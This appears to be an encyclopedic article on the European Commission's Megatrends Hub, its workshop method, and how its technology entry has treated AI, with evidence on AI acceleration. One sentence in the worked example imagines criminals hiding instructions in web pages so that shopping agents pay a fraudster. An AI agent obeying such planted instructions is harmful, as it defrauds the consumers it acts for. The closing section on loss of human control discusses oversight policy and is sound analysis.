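# The European Commission's Megatrends Hub and its entry on technological change and hyperconnectivity

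## What the Megatrends Hub is

The Megatrends Hub is a public website where the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), describes fourteen forces that it expects to shape the world for decades. They include climate change, urbanisation, migration, and "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity", the entry that covers artificial intelligence (AI). Hyperconnectivity here means the linking of people, devices, computers and data through the internet. The Commission built the site mainly for officials who prepare EU policy and want to check how a plan might fare in a changed world, but anyone may read it and reuse it under a Creative Commons licence.

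### The Joint Research Centre and the launch of the Hub

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science and knowledge service, runs the Hub. The JRC began with nuclear research under the Euratom Treaty of 1957 and widened its work to the environment and renewable energy in the 1970s. By early 2018 it had 2,787 staff at six sites in five countries, according to its *Annual report 2017* (2018). The JRC supplies evidence to the Commission departments that draft laws but does not draft laws itself.

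The JRC's Competence Centre on Foresight develops and edits the site. The Commission launched this team in June 2018 to bring strategic foresight into EU policymaking (European Commission, *About the Competence Centre on Foresight*). Strategic foresight is the structured exploration of possible futures to inform present decisions. The team belongs to the EU Policy Lab, a part of the JRC that combines foresight with behavioural research and design methods.

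The Hub is slightly older than the team that edits it. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) probably launched it for staff of the JRC and the Commission in 2017 and opened it to everyone in 2018, likely by early September. Antal, Florescu and colleagues (2016), in *For-Know Repository*, reported on a 2016 expert workshop on using global trends in foresight. The JRC later counted the Hub's launch among its achievements of 2017, and described the Hub then as an aid to thinking about the future inside the JRC and the Commission. In January 2018 it began a series of lectures to bring the "back office work" behind the Hub to a wider audience, according to the Joint Research Centre's 2020 brochure, *Centre for Advanced Studies*. Knowledge4Policy, the public platform that hosts the Hub, opened in 2018, according to WBC-RTI.info's *Knowledge4Policy platform of the Joint Research Centre*. One of the Hub's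 reading lists, the European Commission's *EC work relevant to accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity*, is dated 3 September 2018.

### What counts as a megatrend

*EU Foresight*, the European Commission's short guide to the site, gives the fullest definition of megatrends. They are "long-term global driving forces that are observable in the present" and that will probably continue to have a significant influence for a few decades.

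The American writer John Naisbitt coined the word "megatrend" in 1982 for ten large changes in the United States, such as the move from an industrial to an information society. He required an influence lasting seven to ten years or longer. Later researchers set stricter criteria. The German scholarly chapter *Trends und Megatrends als Ansatz der modernen Zukunftsforschung*, by Göll, puts the minimum at fifteen years and adds that some colleagues want thirty. Göll also expects a megatrend to affect most areas of life, to reach all regions (if at different speeds), and to strengthen or weaken other megatrends. People have been moving into cities for more than five thousand years, but for most of that time in only a few regions, and Göll reserves the word for the worldwide and much faster urbanisation of the last two or three decades. He concedes that it is hard to give a definition valid for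 everyone, because people use megatrends, and sometimes create them, for very different purposes.

The term "megatrend" is easy to confuse with related terms such as "trend" and "weak signal". A trend is smaller than a megatrend. Cardiff University's *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* defines a trend as something that began in the past, is happening now and has enough momentum to continue. The spread of remote work is a trend, and the Joint Research Centre groups it with automation and the gig economy under the megatrend "changing nature of work". A weak signal is an early sign of a change that may never happen. A typical example would be a small cluster of papers on a material that no company makes yet. In one project, the Joint Research Centre used text mining to find 256 weak signals of new technology in the scientific literature.

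A forecast is a statement about what will happen, often a number extrapolated from past data, such as a world population of 9.7 billion by 2050. In *Strategic foresight* (2025), a Joint Research Centre (JRC) course for EU staff, the trainers warn that forecasts often come close in the short term but miss "black swans", rare events that nobody saw coming. A scenario describes a whole possible future, and scenarios come in sets. One might have European farms running almost without people in 2045, and another in the set might have farmers giving up digital tools after a run of cyberattacks. In *The Megatrends Hub*, an earlier JRC course, Hakami, Ghiran and colleagues (2020) wrote that megatrends analysis yields "THE story of the future", while scenario planning yields two or more stories. Spitz (2024), in *Why shifting from prediction to foresight can help us plan for future disruption*, recommends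 scenarios as an alternative to prediction because they describe more than one future.

In practice the boundaries are loose. The population figure above comes from the JRC's own summary of a megatrend, and several other summaries also rely on forecasts.

### The fourteen megatrends

The front page, the European Commission's *The Megatrends Hub*, presents the following list. The short explanations draw on the Commission's own summaries.

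1. Accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity
2. Aggravating resource scarcity
3. Changing nature of work
4. Changing security paradigm: more kinds of threat, and more kinds of people behind them
5. Climate change and environmental degradation
6. Continuing urbanisation
7. Diversification of education and learning: more learning online, outside school and throughout life
8. Widening inequalities
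9. Expanding influence of East and South: the shift of economic power from Western countries and Japan to emerging economies
10. Growing consumption
11. Increasing demographic imbalances: ageing or shrinking populations in some regions, young and growing ones in others
12. Increasing influence of new governing systems: the larger part that non-state actors, social media and international bodies play in public decisions
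13. Increasing significance of migration
14. Shifting health challenges: fewer infectious diseases, more illness from unhealthy lifestyles and pollution

The Hub has listed fourteen megatrends since its launch, and its editors have changed the wording only slightly. In 2020, Hakami and colleagues still used the earlier terms "growing consumerism" and "increasing inequalities".

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) condenses each megatrend into a two-paragraph card for group workshops and for officials who assess the likely effects of planned laws. In the 2023 set, AI is named only on the technology card, as a driver of automation and as a field that needs regulation, although four other cards cover things that AI systems do.

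On the work card, the JRC expects automation to replace routine tasks, raise demand for new skills and free people for "more complex and creative tasks". It expects growth by 2030 in jobs that require higher education, social skills and digital skills. This view was conventional, and already doubtful in 2023, when chatbots were writing essays and code for millions of users. On the security card, the JRC describes drones, autonomous systems and armed robots as "transforming the battlefield" and shaping the arsenals of China, Russia and the United States. The card also covers disinformation and election interference, but doesn't connect either to machines that generate text or images.

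The JRC discusses only digital tools and online platforms on the education card. It thinks the traditional link between education and schools could weaken as informal learning gains recognition, but it does not mention software that teaches. The card on governing systems comes closest to the usual concerns of AI policy. The JRC reports there that automated decision-making is increasing and links it to problems of fairness, accountability, transparency and bias, with consequences for human rights. An official who reads only the technology card, or who searches the set for the term "AI", will therefore miss the military and administrative uses of AI.

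### How the JRC writes an entry and keeps it current

To document a megatrend, the JRC asks experts from across its research teams to gather figures and other findings from sources that it regards as authoritative. The experts use these to summarise how the trend has developed so far. They also add the range of views that different groups hold about its future, a few pointers to possible implications, and references. The European Commission explains in its guide that many of the sources come from outside the Commission.

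Outsiders may also contribute, under rules in the European Commission's *Invitation to contribute*. A contributor emails the JRC, names the megatrend and the part of the entry concerned, and explains in 50 words why a development, a forecast or an implication matters. Someone who proposes an indicator sends the graph with a title of up to ten words. Every contribution needs a full reference, a link to the original and a note of any copyright limits. An editorial board at the JRC checks the submissions, selects those it finds significant and edits them for publication. The procedure favours small additions, because 50 words leave little room to argue that an entry has the wrong emphasis or that a fifteenth megatrend is missing.

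The JRC says in a disclaimer that the text is a tool for reflection and "does not convey any position of the European Commission". This fits the list of megatrends less well than the text of the entries, since the Commission states in the same guide that it "has decided to monitor" these fourteen and gives no criteria for the choice beyond the definition. Some of the cards also go beyond description. On the resource card, the JRC calls lower consumption in rich countries urgent, and on the security card it advises the EU to pool resources and reduce its industrial dependence on foreign countries.

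The European Commission describes the updating as "continuous" and aims to keep the information broadly up to date. In September 2025, the Joint Research Centre's trainers used the more cautious phrase "updated periodically", which the dates on the pages support. The front page is dated 10 November 2025, and the invitation to contributors is dated 31 July 2019. A second overview of the fourteen megatrends, the European Commission's *Megatrends Hub*, is dated 25 January 2023, and twelve of its fourteen one-line summaries are identical to those on the 2025 front page. On both pages, the consumer class is expected to reach almost 5 billion people by 2030, "1.3 billion more people with increased purchasing power than today", although the pages are dated almost three years apart.

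Old dates can also mislead. The reading list dated 3 September 2018 includes a JRC report from 2020, so someone edited the page without changing its date. A near-duplicate, the European Commission's *Policy papers and projects relevant to accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity*, is dated 20 March 2020 and opens with the same works. Readers who want to know how current a statement is have to check the sources cited for it.

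### The objection to megatrend lists

Critics attacked the idea almost as soon as it became popular. In a review titled *Megatrends*, Goldman (1983) judged Naisbitt's bestseller "conceptually indefensible and statistically unreliable". Goldman was criticising one popular author, but a deeper objection applies to any list of megatrends, however carefully compiled. Anyone who calls a development a megatrend has already decided which way it is going and that it will keep going.

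Göll's account of the concept shows how this happens, although he works with megatrends himself. Two of the features he requires are direction and robustness, which he defines as the ability to survive backlashes without losing momentum. Anyone who accepts this can treat each reversal as a passing setback, and so learn late, or never, that the trend has ended. Göll also points out that every megatrend on the usual lists has critics and counter-trends, and that a megatrend can even provoke its own opposition. Naisbitt's example was the wish for physical closeness, which grew as technology filled daily life.

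The futurist Steinmüller goes further, arguing in *Beyond megatrends* that megatrends reveal more about the spirit of their time than about possible futures. He suggests considering them alongside wild cards, or disruptive surprises. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (2024), which has worked with megatrends for decades, acknowledges that they "only tell us part of the story", because the future also depends on less stable forces, above all human decisions.

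The Hub is open to this criticism. Nine of its fourteen titles begin with a word for growth, worsening or continuation, such as "accelerating" or "widening". Hakami and colleagues treat the direction as settled in the questions they wrote for course participants. For example, they ask officials how increasing global demand for goods will affect their issue, but not whether demand will increase. The course includes a step with wild cards, in which participants imagine how a megatrend could become more disruptive, but not how it could end. The texts under the titles are less rigid. On the 2023 card about the East and South, the Joint Research Centre reports that globalisation has slowed and is fragmenting, and on the inequality card it reports that fewer people live in extreme poverty.

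The Joint Research Centre replies that nobody should read the entries as predictions. Its *What is strategic foresight?* denies that foresight is a crystal ball, and its trainers described foresight in the 2025 course as "not predictions, not projections, not forecasts". The European Commission's guide recommends using the megatrends as a quick check early in policymaking or as raw material for scenarios. This is a good answer for a team that uses the list to find things it has overlooked, since such a team loses little if one of the fourteen megatrends later reverses.

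It is less convincing as a description of the texts. The European Commission tells visitors to the front page that megatrends can help them identify "probable and preferable futures". The definition of megatrends has also become stronger. When the Joint Research Centre announced the Hub, it wrote that megatrends "could have significant influence" on the future, but the front page now uses "will most likely". The training material has become less emphatic, changing from "THE story of the future" in the 2020 course to a "systemic view, story of the future" in the Joint Research Centre's 2025 course.

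## How the megatrends workshop developed and how it works

Alongside the Hub, the JRC developed the megatrends workshop, a group exercise in which officials spend half a day working out what the megatrends mean for a policy issue. JRC documents also call it the engagement tool or the implications assessment tool. The website and the workshop grew out of For-Know, a JRC project that aimed to find what Antal and colleagues called "new, quicker and effective ways" of getting policymakers to think about the future.

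### The 2016 pilot

The For-Know team piloted the exercise in Brussels on 18 November 2016. The 31 participants were mostly JRC staff and foresight experts from universities, consultancies, governments and international organisations. The policymakers the team was designing the tool for did not take part, so the participants played their roles.

Participants split into groups on the future of food, education and governance. Each group read a short description of its topic and picked a narrower task. The groups then spent 40 minutes placing 18 trend cards on a chart. The horizontal axis ran from low to high impact by 2030, and the vertical axis separated trends that policymakers understood and addressed well from those they underestimated, misunderstood or failed to address. The groups kept the cards with high impact and poor understanding. In the next 40 minutes they argued until only the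 critical cards remained, and listed three or four opportunities and challenges that followed from them. Finally, they drew a road map for 2016 to 2030, with actions, people responsible and indicators of progress. They pitched their results in 60 seconds, as if they had met Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, in a lift.

The fullest record comes from a discussion of governance among three outside experts. AI and automated decisions were listed as a possible theme on their topic sheet, but they chose identity and trust. They cut the 18 trends to three and then concentrated on one, "competing values and lifestyles", which they renamed "evolving identity dynamics". From it they derived fifteen opportunities, ten of which they thought could begin at once. The moderators suggested that the most interesting result might be Europe's potential to lead the world towards a "post-nation"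 order. These very ambitious ideas came from a single card in a couple of hours, and the exercise did not test whether any of them was feasible. The trend these experts considered most neglected has no counterpart among the Hub's fourteen megatrends. AI did come up in the pitches. According to one on governance, the technology would advance whatever the rules, and institutions should embrace it.

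On a short questionnaire, participants praised the attractive cards, the clear structure and the speed. One complained, "I didn't read the 18 trends, so policy people won't". Others objected that too many cards ended up in the high-impact corner, and that the exercise ignored how trends affect one another. Some thought the directions of the trends were fixed in advance, with too little room for counter-trends. Another comment was that the discarded trends would sometimes have been the most interesting. One participant wrote that the road map "works very well", while another thought it had too many dimensions to be clear. Antal and colleagues left out repetitions when they compiled the answers, so the number of people who shared each view is unknown.

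### The 2020 version, step by step

By 2020 the JRC was teaching a revised exercise. In the European Commission's course from that year, Hakami and colleagues set aside 45 minutes for mapping and 75 minutes for consequences and linkages.

1. Each participant suggests a policy issue, and the group chooses one.
2. Each participant takes three or four random megatrend cards with matching icons, and decides alone where the icons belong on a poster. Only then do the participants compare their placements and discuss them.
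3. The group picks out the megatrends that rank high on relevance and low or medium on awareness and knowledge.
4. For each of these, the group writes down the possible consequences for the issue in the short and long term.
5. The group identifies linkages between the megatrends and counts how many go into and out of each one.
6. The group turns the less relevant megatrends into wild cards, by asking what would make them highly influential or cause a major disruption.
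7. The group fills in a reporting template.

On the poster, the Joint Research Centre divides both axes into low, medium and high, and only the megatrends in two of the nine resulting boxes go forward. Relevance includes the expected size of the effects. For awareness and knowledge, participants have to consider whether the project's target group is aware of the megatrend's influence, whether people recognise and understand its impact, and how much evidence links the megatrend to the issue. These answers can easily differ, but the icon can only go in one place. For example, researchers may have strong evidence for a link that the target group has never heard of.

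Several features of the 2020 version match complaints from the pilot. Participants each take three or four cards instead of having to read 18. The random draw resembles one expert's suggestion of pulling trends blindly out of a bag. The linkage count deals with relationships between trends, and the wild cards allow some discarded trends to be reconsidered. The 2020 version drops the road map and the question of whether policy already addresses a trend, which one participant had wanted to separate from awareness. Antal and colleagues expected the feedback to help them refine the process, and planned to test it throughout 2017. But Hakami and colleagues give no reasons for the changes, so the connection is only plausible. The complaint about fixed directions seems to have had little effect on the titles of the megatrends.

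### Later versions and the tool's present place

The JRC's later descriptions of the workshop put more weight on policy implications. In the presentation *Foresight for Better Regulation in the European Commission*, Stoermer (2022), a member of the JRC's foresight team, tells users to set a horizon of at least ten years and name the problem behind the policy. For the EU scheme that supplies schools with fruit, vegetables and milk, that problem is children's eating habits. The group picks relevant but less familiar megatrends and works out how they would affect those habits. It then considers how the problem would change and how that would affect the policy's objectives and options. Stoermer allows three hours for the workshop and also accepts a desk analysis in its place.

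The 2023 card set ends with a summary in four steps: mapping the megatrends, long-term developments and consequences for the issue, implications for policy, and new policy options. The Joint Research Centre warns there against examining megatrends in isolation, because they depend on one another, but the summary has no separate step for linkages or wild cards, and neither does Stoermer's outline. The summary and the outline are both brief, however, and a facilitator may well still use the longer procedure.

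The Joint Research Centre's short guide to the site, *What is the Megatrends Hub*, recommends the workshop as an early check for teams that combine several disciplines and understand the issue. Its 2025 *Foresight menu* similarly places the workshop among the methods for understanding change over time. It puts stress-testing, which checks how a policy would perform under different conditions, in a separate group for options and strategies. These descriptions fit the exercise better than the promise of "new policy options" on the 2023 cards, since a group that has spent its morning on consequences has little time left to design policy options.

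The workshop has remained prominent. The Competence Centre on Foresight's *Collection of Foresight Engagement Tools*, updated on 3 September 2026, lists it first among eleven tools. The others include a set of four scenarios for the EU's position in 2040 and the futures wheel, an exercise in tracing the direct and indirect effects of one change.

### A worked example: AI agents that shop for consumers

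In this hypothetical example, a team of officials is preparing policy on AI agents that compare offers, place orders and pay on a consumer's behalf. The team takes consumers as its target group and, to keep the example short, looks at only five megatrends.

| Megatrend | Relevance | Awareness and knowledge | Outcome | Linkages in | Linkages out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity | High | High | Drops out | 1 | 4 |
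| Growing consumption | High | Medium | Goes forward | 1 | 1 |
| Widening inequalities | High | Low | Goes forward | 2 | 0 |
| Increasing influence of new governing systems | High | Low | Goes forward | 2 | 1 |
| Changing security paradigm | Medium | Low | Becomes a wild card | 1 | 1 |

The team takes three megatrends forward and writes down their consequences. Under consumption, it notes that agents may soon renew subscriptions and reorder goods without anyone checking the bill. In the long run, sellers may design their offers for software instead of people. Under inequalities, it notes that consumers who can afford a better agent may get better prices. Under new governing systems, it notes that a few companies that provide agents may decide which sellers a consumer sees, and so make rules that legislators would normally make.

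The team then draws seven linkages. Four run from technology, one to each of the other megatrends. A fifth runs from consumption to technology, because spending on agents pays for their development. A sixth runs from security to new governing systems, because fraud would lead the agent companies to write their own rules. The last runs from new governing systems to inequalities, because those rules would affect who gets the good offers.

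The technology card was dropped from a workshop about AI, and there is a case for leaving it out. The Joint Research Centre's 2025 course lists "Uncover blind spots!" among the purposes of working with megatrends, and officials who deal with AI agents every day gain little from hearing that AI matters. They will also still discuss the technology under the other headings, as this team did.

The selection rule has a weakness, because people can be well aware of a technology and still have a poor idea of where it is going. A team may know today's shopping agents well and be wrong about those of ten years from now. Familiarity is an especially bad reason to skip discussing AI, which changes from month to month. The outcome also depends on one judgement. If the team had decided that consumers know about agents but understand them poorly, it would have placed the icon at medium, and the card would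 have gone forward. In the guide, the Joint Research Centre says the method makes it possible to consider "all relevant megatrends" together, but the selection rule removes relevant megatrends that people already know.

Counting linkages only partly brings technology back. If the team counts across all five megatrends, technology has five linkages, more than any other megatrend in the example, and the team would see at a glance that it drives the rest. The three megatrends that went forward have only one linkage among them, from new governing systems to inequalities. Hakami and colleagues do not specify which megatrends to include in the count. The count also comes after the group has written down the consequences, and no later step returns a megatrend with many linkages to the discussion.

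The wild-card step helps with security. For example, the team might imagine criminals hiding instructions in web pages so that thousands of agents pay the same fraudster in one afternoon. But Hakami and colleagues reserve this step for less relevant megatrends, so the technology card, which is too familiar to go forward, can't become a wild card either. A facilitator could easily fix this by asking the group to also discuss the card with the most linkages, however well everyone thinks they know it.

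### Evidence that the workshop changes decisions

The published evidence is mostly about whether people use foresight and like it. The 2016 questionnaire recorded experts' opinions of an early version. In January 2025 the JRC's EU Policy Lab let advisers to the new Commissioners try several methods, including the megatrends assessment, and its *Navigating uncertainty* (2025) reports positive feedback. At the same event, senior managers from the departments for agriculture, international partnerships and climate gave examples from their own experience of other foresight work, such as scenarios for the EU's climate risk assessment. None of them cited a decision that a megatrends workshop had changed.

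An extended edition of the *Foresight menu* from the Joint Research Centre (JRC) includes case studies. One of them, on the future of farming, began with the fourteen megatrends and led to a report, a set of imagined farmers of 2040 and another workshop tool. The JRC describes its benefit for policy as emerging issues "to be considered by policymakers". The JRC claims much more for a study on customs, which used scenarios, a scan for early signs of change and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. It says the resulting vision underpinned the Customs Union Action Plan. The JRC is evidently willing to report influence on policy, so its silence about the megatrends workshop is some evidence that the workshop has had none. The evidence is weak, because a half-day exercise leaves fewer traces than a long study even when it changes someone's mind.

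Evidence from outside the JRC has similar limits. Anghel (2024), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, examined 63 of the Commission's impact assessments and found that dedicated foresight studies supported nine of them, which measures how often such studies were used. The Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC, 2025) complains of "superficial mentions of megatrends" in such assessments. A mention doesn't show that the megatrend influenced the document.

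The difficulty extends to foresight in general. Cox, Swift and Rhisiart (2015), in *Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies*, reviewed the international literature for the EU's workplace safety agency and interviewed fifteen experts. They found little evidence of impact, especially from policymakers. The evidence they did find suggested that foresight affects how officials work together more than the policies they adopt, partly because political events and other influences also shape those policies. The JRC's trainers say that foresight helps people overcome "tunnel thinking". However, *Polyscene* (2026), a paper that argues for automating scenario planning, reports mixed evidence that scenario workshops counter tunnel vision and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to one's first idea).

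A direct test of the megatrends workshop would not be hard to design. The JRC could ask teams to write down their policy options before and after the workshop, and compare the results with those of teams that spent the same half day discussing their issue without the cards. It would then have to follow both groups' options for several years, as Cox and colleagues recommend for foresight studies, to see whether any of the differences remained in a proposal.

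## What the technology entry has said about AI, 2018 to 2025

The technology entry has had three main forms: a group of web pages from 2018 and 2019, the two-paragraph card of 2023, and a web text that the JRC last updated on 10 November 2025. AI appears in all of them. The early pages contain patent shares, company counts and target dates, while the 2025 text has no figures.

### The European Environment Agency's version of 2015

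The megatrend is older than the Hub. In 2015 the European Environment Agency, the EU's environmental reporting body, listed "accelerating technological change" as the fourth of eleven global megatrends. Ribeiro and Zamparutti (2015) explained in *Assessment of global megatrends* that new technologies were spreading faster. Telephones and radios took more than 30 years to reach a quarter of the US population in the early 1900s, while the World Wide Web took seven. Costs were also falling exponentially. A megabyte of computer memory cost almost $1 million in 1970, well under $100 in 1990 and about one cent in 2010.

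They described how machine learning lets computers alter their own algorithms while analysing data. They expected computers to replace some doctors in making diagnoses, do legal research, perhaps grade written exams, and take over some of the skilled work of engineers and scientists. They warned that this could lower some wages and shift income from workers to the owners of machines. These forecasts have held up well. They also thought that the acceleration was stable but its direction uncertain. The Hub's editors did not keep this distinction.

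### The pages of 2018 and 2019

The JRC's most detailed treatment of AI on the Hub is in *Developments and Forecasts of Accelerating Technological Change and Hyperconnectivity*, a long page of bullet points on Knowledge4Policy. The JRC published the page on 8 August 2018 and last updated it on 11 June 2019, according to the site.

Much of the entry's evidence on AI concerns who controls the technology. The 2,000 companies that spend the most on research and development (R&D) own about 75% of the patent families related to AI. A patent family is a set of patents that protect one invention in several countries, and this count covers the world's five largest patent offices. The top 200 of these companies account for about 70% of the group's R&D spending. The JRC expected the number of "influential technology companies" to fall from 70 in 2017 to 30 by 2030 and possibly 10 by 2050, and wrote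 of a growing "digital oligarchy". It also reported that China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The JRC credited AI and connected devices with wider access to information, goods and services. It listed the drawbacks as the erosion of privacy, misinformation, misuse of data, cyberattacks, and stronger weapons for states and other groups. It believed that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, were starting a "third revolution in warfare". It thought these weapons might save lives through greater precision, but that people could misuse them.

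The JRC suggested, as one of the health benefits, that AI might identify people likely to harm themselves or others "long before thoughts turn to action". It gave no warning about this use. The EU has since banned one form of it in the AI Act, which prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

The JRC collected its policy suggestions on a separate page, Knowledge4Policy's *Potential Implications of Accelerating Technological Change and Hyperconnectivity* (2018). There it referred to the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group was drafting and to international standards for AI, including fifteen projects of the engineers' association IEEE on subjects such as algorithmic bias, transparency and the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. It also proposed a "technology-readiness index", similar to a German index of digitalisation,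 to show how well companies and public support in each region were prepared for new technology. The JRC suggested that governments could bring autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and make technology transfers to countries such as China depend on peaceful use. To deal with unemployment, they could align businesses' taxes and social contributions with the productivity gains from automation.

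These suggestions are far more specific than anything in the later versions, although the JRC seldom said who should carry them out. The editors also updated the page unevenly. It is dated 13 September 2018 and lists the ethics guidelines as a draft due for public comment at the end of that year. Yet it also lists the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which governments adopted in May 2019, after the expert group had published its finished guidelines.

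### Teleportation and the time telegraph

The entry's oddest forecast, which is unrelated to AI, is on the 2019 page, where the JRC wrote that teleportation, a "future-times camera" and a "backwards time telegraph" could be available "in about 10 years", which means 2028 or 2029. The page opens with a list of "already existing technologies" that includes computer-controlled telepathy.

Photon teleportation, also on that list, is real, but it transfers the quantum state of one particle to another without moving any object. Messages to the past are only theoretical. Physics World describes work by Kaiyuan Ji, Mark Wilde and Seth Lloyd, who calculated how much information a channel into the past could carry if a path through spacetime looped back on itself. Nothing in that work suggests anyone could build such a channel by 2029.

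A page on the Greek government's foresight site, *Rapid technological development and Hyper connectivity*, has almost the same list of existing technologies but adds the words "some still at research level". That caveat would have fixed much of the JRC's opening sentence, but not the part about the telegraph.

The JRC's experts and editorial board let this forecast of a time telegraph through. Either someone added it in the June 2019 update, or the editors left it in place when they revised the page. The JRC also put China's 2017 R&D spending at $496 billion in one passage and about $378.6 billion in another, both adjusted for purchasing power. This error may matter more to officials, because any reader can dismiss a time telegraph but few would know which spending figure to use. The AI figures appear in the same kind of bullet list, so an official would be wise to trace them to their sources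 before quoting them.

The pages from 2018 and 2019 are still online. One copy of the developments page links to items from May and June 2026 and shows the message "Missing content item" in four places where graphics used to be. Only the date indicates that the text is outdated.

### The 2023 card and the text of November 2025

The current version, Knowledge4Policy's *Accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity*, revises the Joint Research Centre's 2023 card and opens with the same sentence.

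| Subject | 2023 card | Text of 10 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Drives technological advances, together with machine learning, robotics and the Internet of Things | "(Generative) AI" is one of several fields in which progress is accelerating |
| Other technologies | The metaverse, new means of transport, alternative fuels | Neurotechnology, biotechnology, quantum computing, quantum sensors |
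| Hyperconnectivity | A one-sentence definition | In the title only |
| Harms | General concerns about security, privacy and ethics | The same, plus cybersecurity threats, digital inequality, misinformation and tech addiction |
| Environment | Technology helps to cut emissions | The same, plus the footprint of digital infrastructure |
| Figures and sources | None | None |

Most of these changes are improvements. The metaverse, a shared virtual world that technology companies promoted heavily in the early 2020s, was a poor example of a force that lasts for decades. Coverage of digital infrastructure's footprint was overdue, since Ribeiro and Zamparutti had reported in 2015 that computing and communications used about 8% of the EU's electricity in 2005. Among the harms, the JRC has restored cybersecurity, digital inequality and misinformation, which were all on the 2018 and 2019 pages.

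In 2023 the JRC presented AI as a driver of other technologies, but in 2025 it presented AI as one item in a list. The 2023 description fits late 2026 better, because AI is now speeding up research, including research on AI itself.

The short versions also lack the evidence on economic concentration. The JRC still calls for "strategic autonomy" in critical technologies, meaning that Europe should not depend on others for them. But the current text leaves out the facts that make autonomy a problem, namely how few companies own the patents and how Europe compares with China and the United States.

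### How the older claims stand in late 2026

The JRC reported that China planned to lead in AI by 2030, a deadline still more than three years away. China already leads by volume. Futurium's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, a Commission summary of JRC research, puts China's share of worldwide generative AI activity, including research, patents and business operations, at 60%, against 12% for the United States and 7% for the EU. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap in quality between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. So China does not yet clearly lead in capability, but the 2030 aim is realistic.

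Nobody can properly score the forecast about influential technology companies, because the JRC did not define "influential" or name the 70 companies it started from. The forecast also makes little allowance for newcomers such as Anthropic, which did not exist in 2017 and is now one of the leading AI developers.

The warning about autonomous weapons has held up best. When the JRC made its suggestion in 2018, governments were already discussing such weapons in Geneva under the same UN convention, and a group of governmental experts had first met there in 2017. Governments have long disagreed about whether any rules should be legally binding. An official who read the JRC's warning in 2018 would have been well prepared for this dispute. The current technology entry contains nothing about the dispute.

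### Is technological change accelerating?

The JRC has never settled on one meaning of "accelerating". Ribeiro and Zamparutti used it for faster adoption and for exponential falls in cost, but an exponential fall can happen at a constant rate. In their own example, the price of computer memory fell about ten-thousandfold between 1970 and 1990, and again between 1990 and 2010. That is roughly 37% a year in both periods, so progress was very fast but did not speed up.

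On the 2019 page, the JRC wrote that AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and other fields reinforce one another and are "accelerating the rate of acceleration itself". In the 2025 text, it makes the much weaker claim that the pace of technological advances "is accelerating", and gives no measure.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress has sped up. It fitted eight curves to earlier results on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight-line trend since 2023. A pair of straight lines described the results best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Capability jumped once when reasoning models arrived in 2024, then improved two to three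 times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

One of Epoch AI's measures is the time horizon used by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to the February 2026 post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, growth had reached about tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

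The most recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the group spent eleven weeks examining the company's work. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

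METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. This is the closest thing to support for the JRC's bold 2019 claim, because a technology that speeds up its own development could repeatedly raise the rate of progress. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the public report omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

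For AI, the word "accelerating" in the title is justified, at least in the areas that researchers have measured. Epoch AI cautions that its evidence of acceleration comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes models easier to train. It found no acceleration on its fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. None of this work covers neurotechnology or quantum sensors. It also doesn't settle the JRC's further claim that technology is driving changes in society "increasingly fast". Adoption figures like those of 2015 would be more useful for judging that claim than test scores.

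### AI agents and the loss of human control

The current text omits AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks by themselves, and the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Both subjects are now prominent elsewhere. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a summary of that report by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), explains that people have less control over what agents do, so unreliable AI can become a major problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

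The November 2025 text could not have covered publications from 2026, but the EU had already addressed loss of control by then. The Commission's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes it among the risks that providers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce. Officials now have to work out what this means in practice. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse asks what an adequate plan against loss of control would look like for agents, and who should deal with harm that arises only when several agents interact. On the Hub's older pages, the JRC came closest to the subject in a long list of standards, where one line mentions the IEEE project on fail-safe design.

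The JRC has a reasonable defence, since the entry is two paragraphs long and Knowledge4Policy presents the megatrends as a way to "reflect on the future in a systemic way". Workshop participants can raise AI agents themselves. Long lists of new products also date badly, as the metaverse did.

This defence works for agents as a product, but less well for human control. Who makes decisions is a lasting question, and a text about the coming decades should raise it. A single clause on systems that act with little human supervision would have been enough, and there was room for one, since the JRC included tech addiction and quantum sensors. In a text this short, readers will also assume that the risks it names are the important ones, especially officials from other fields, who most need prompting.

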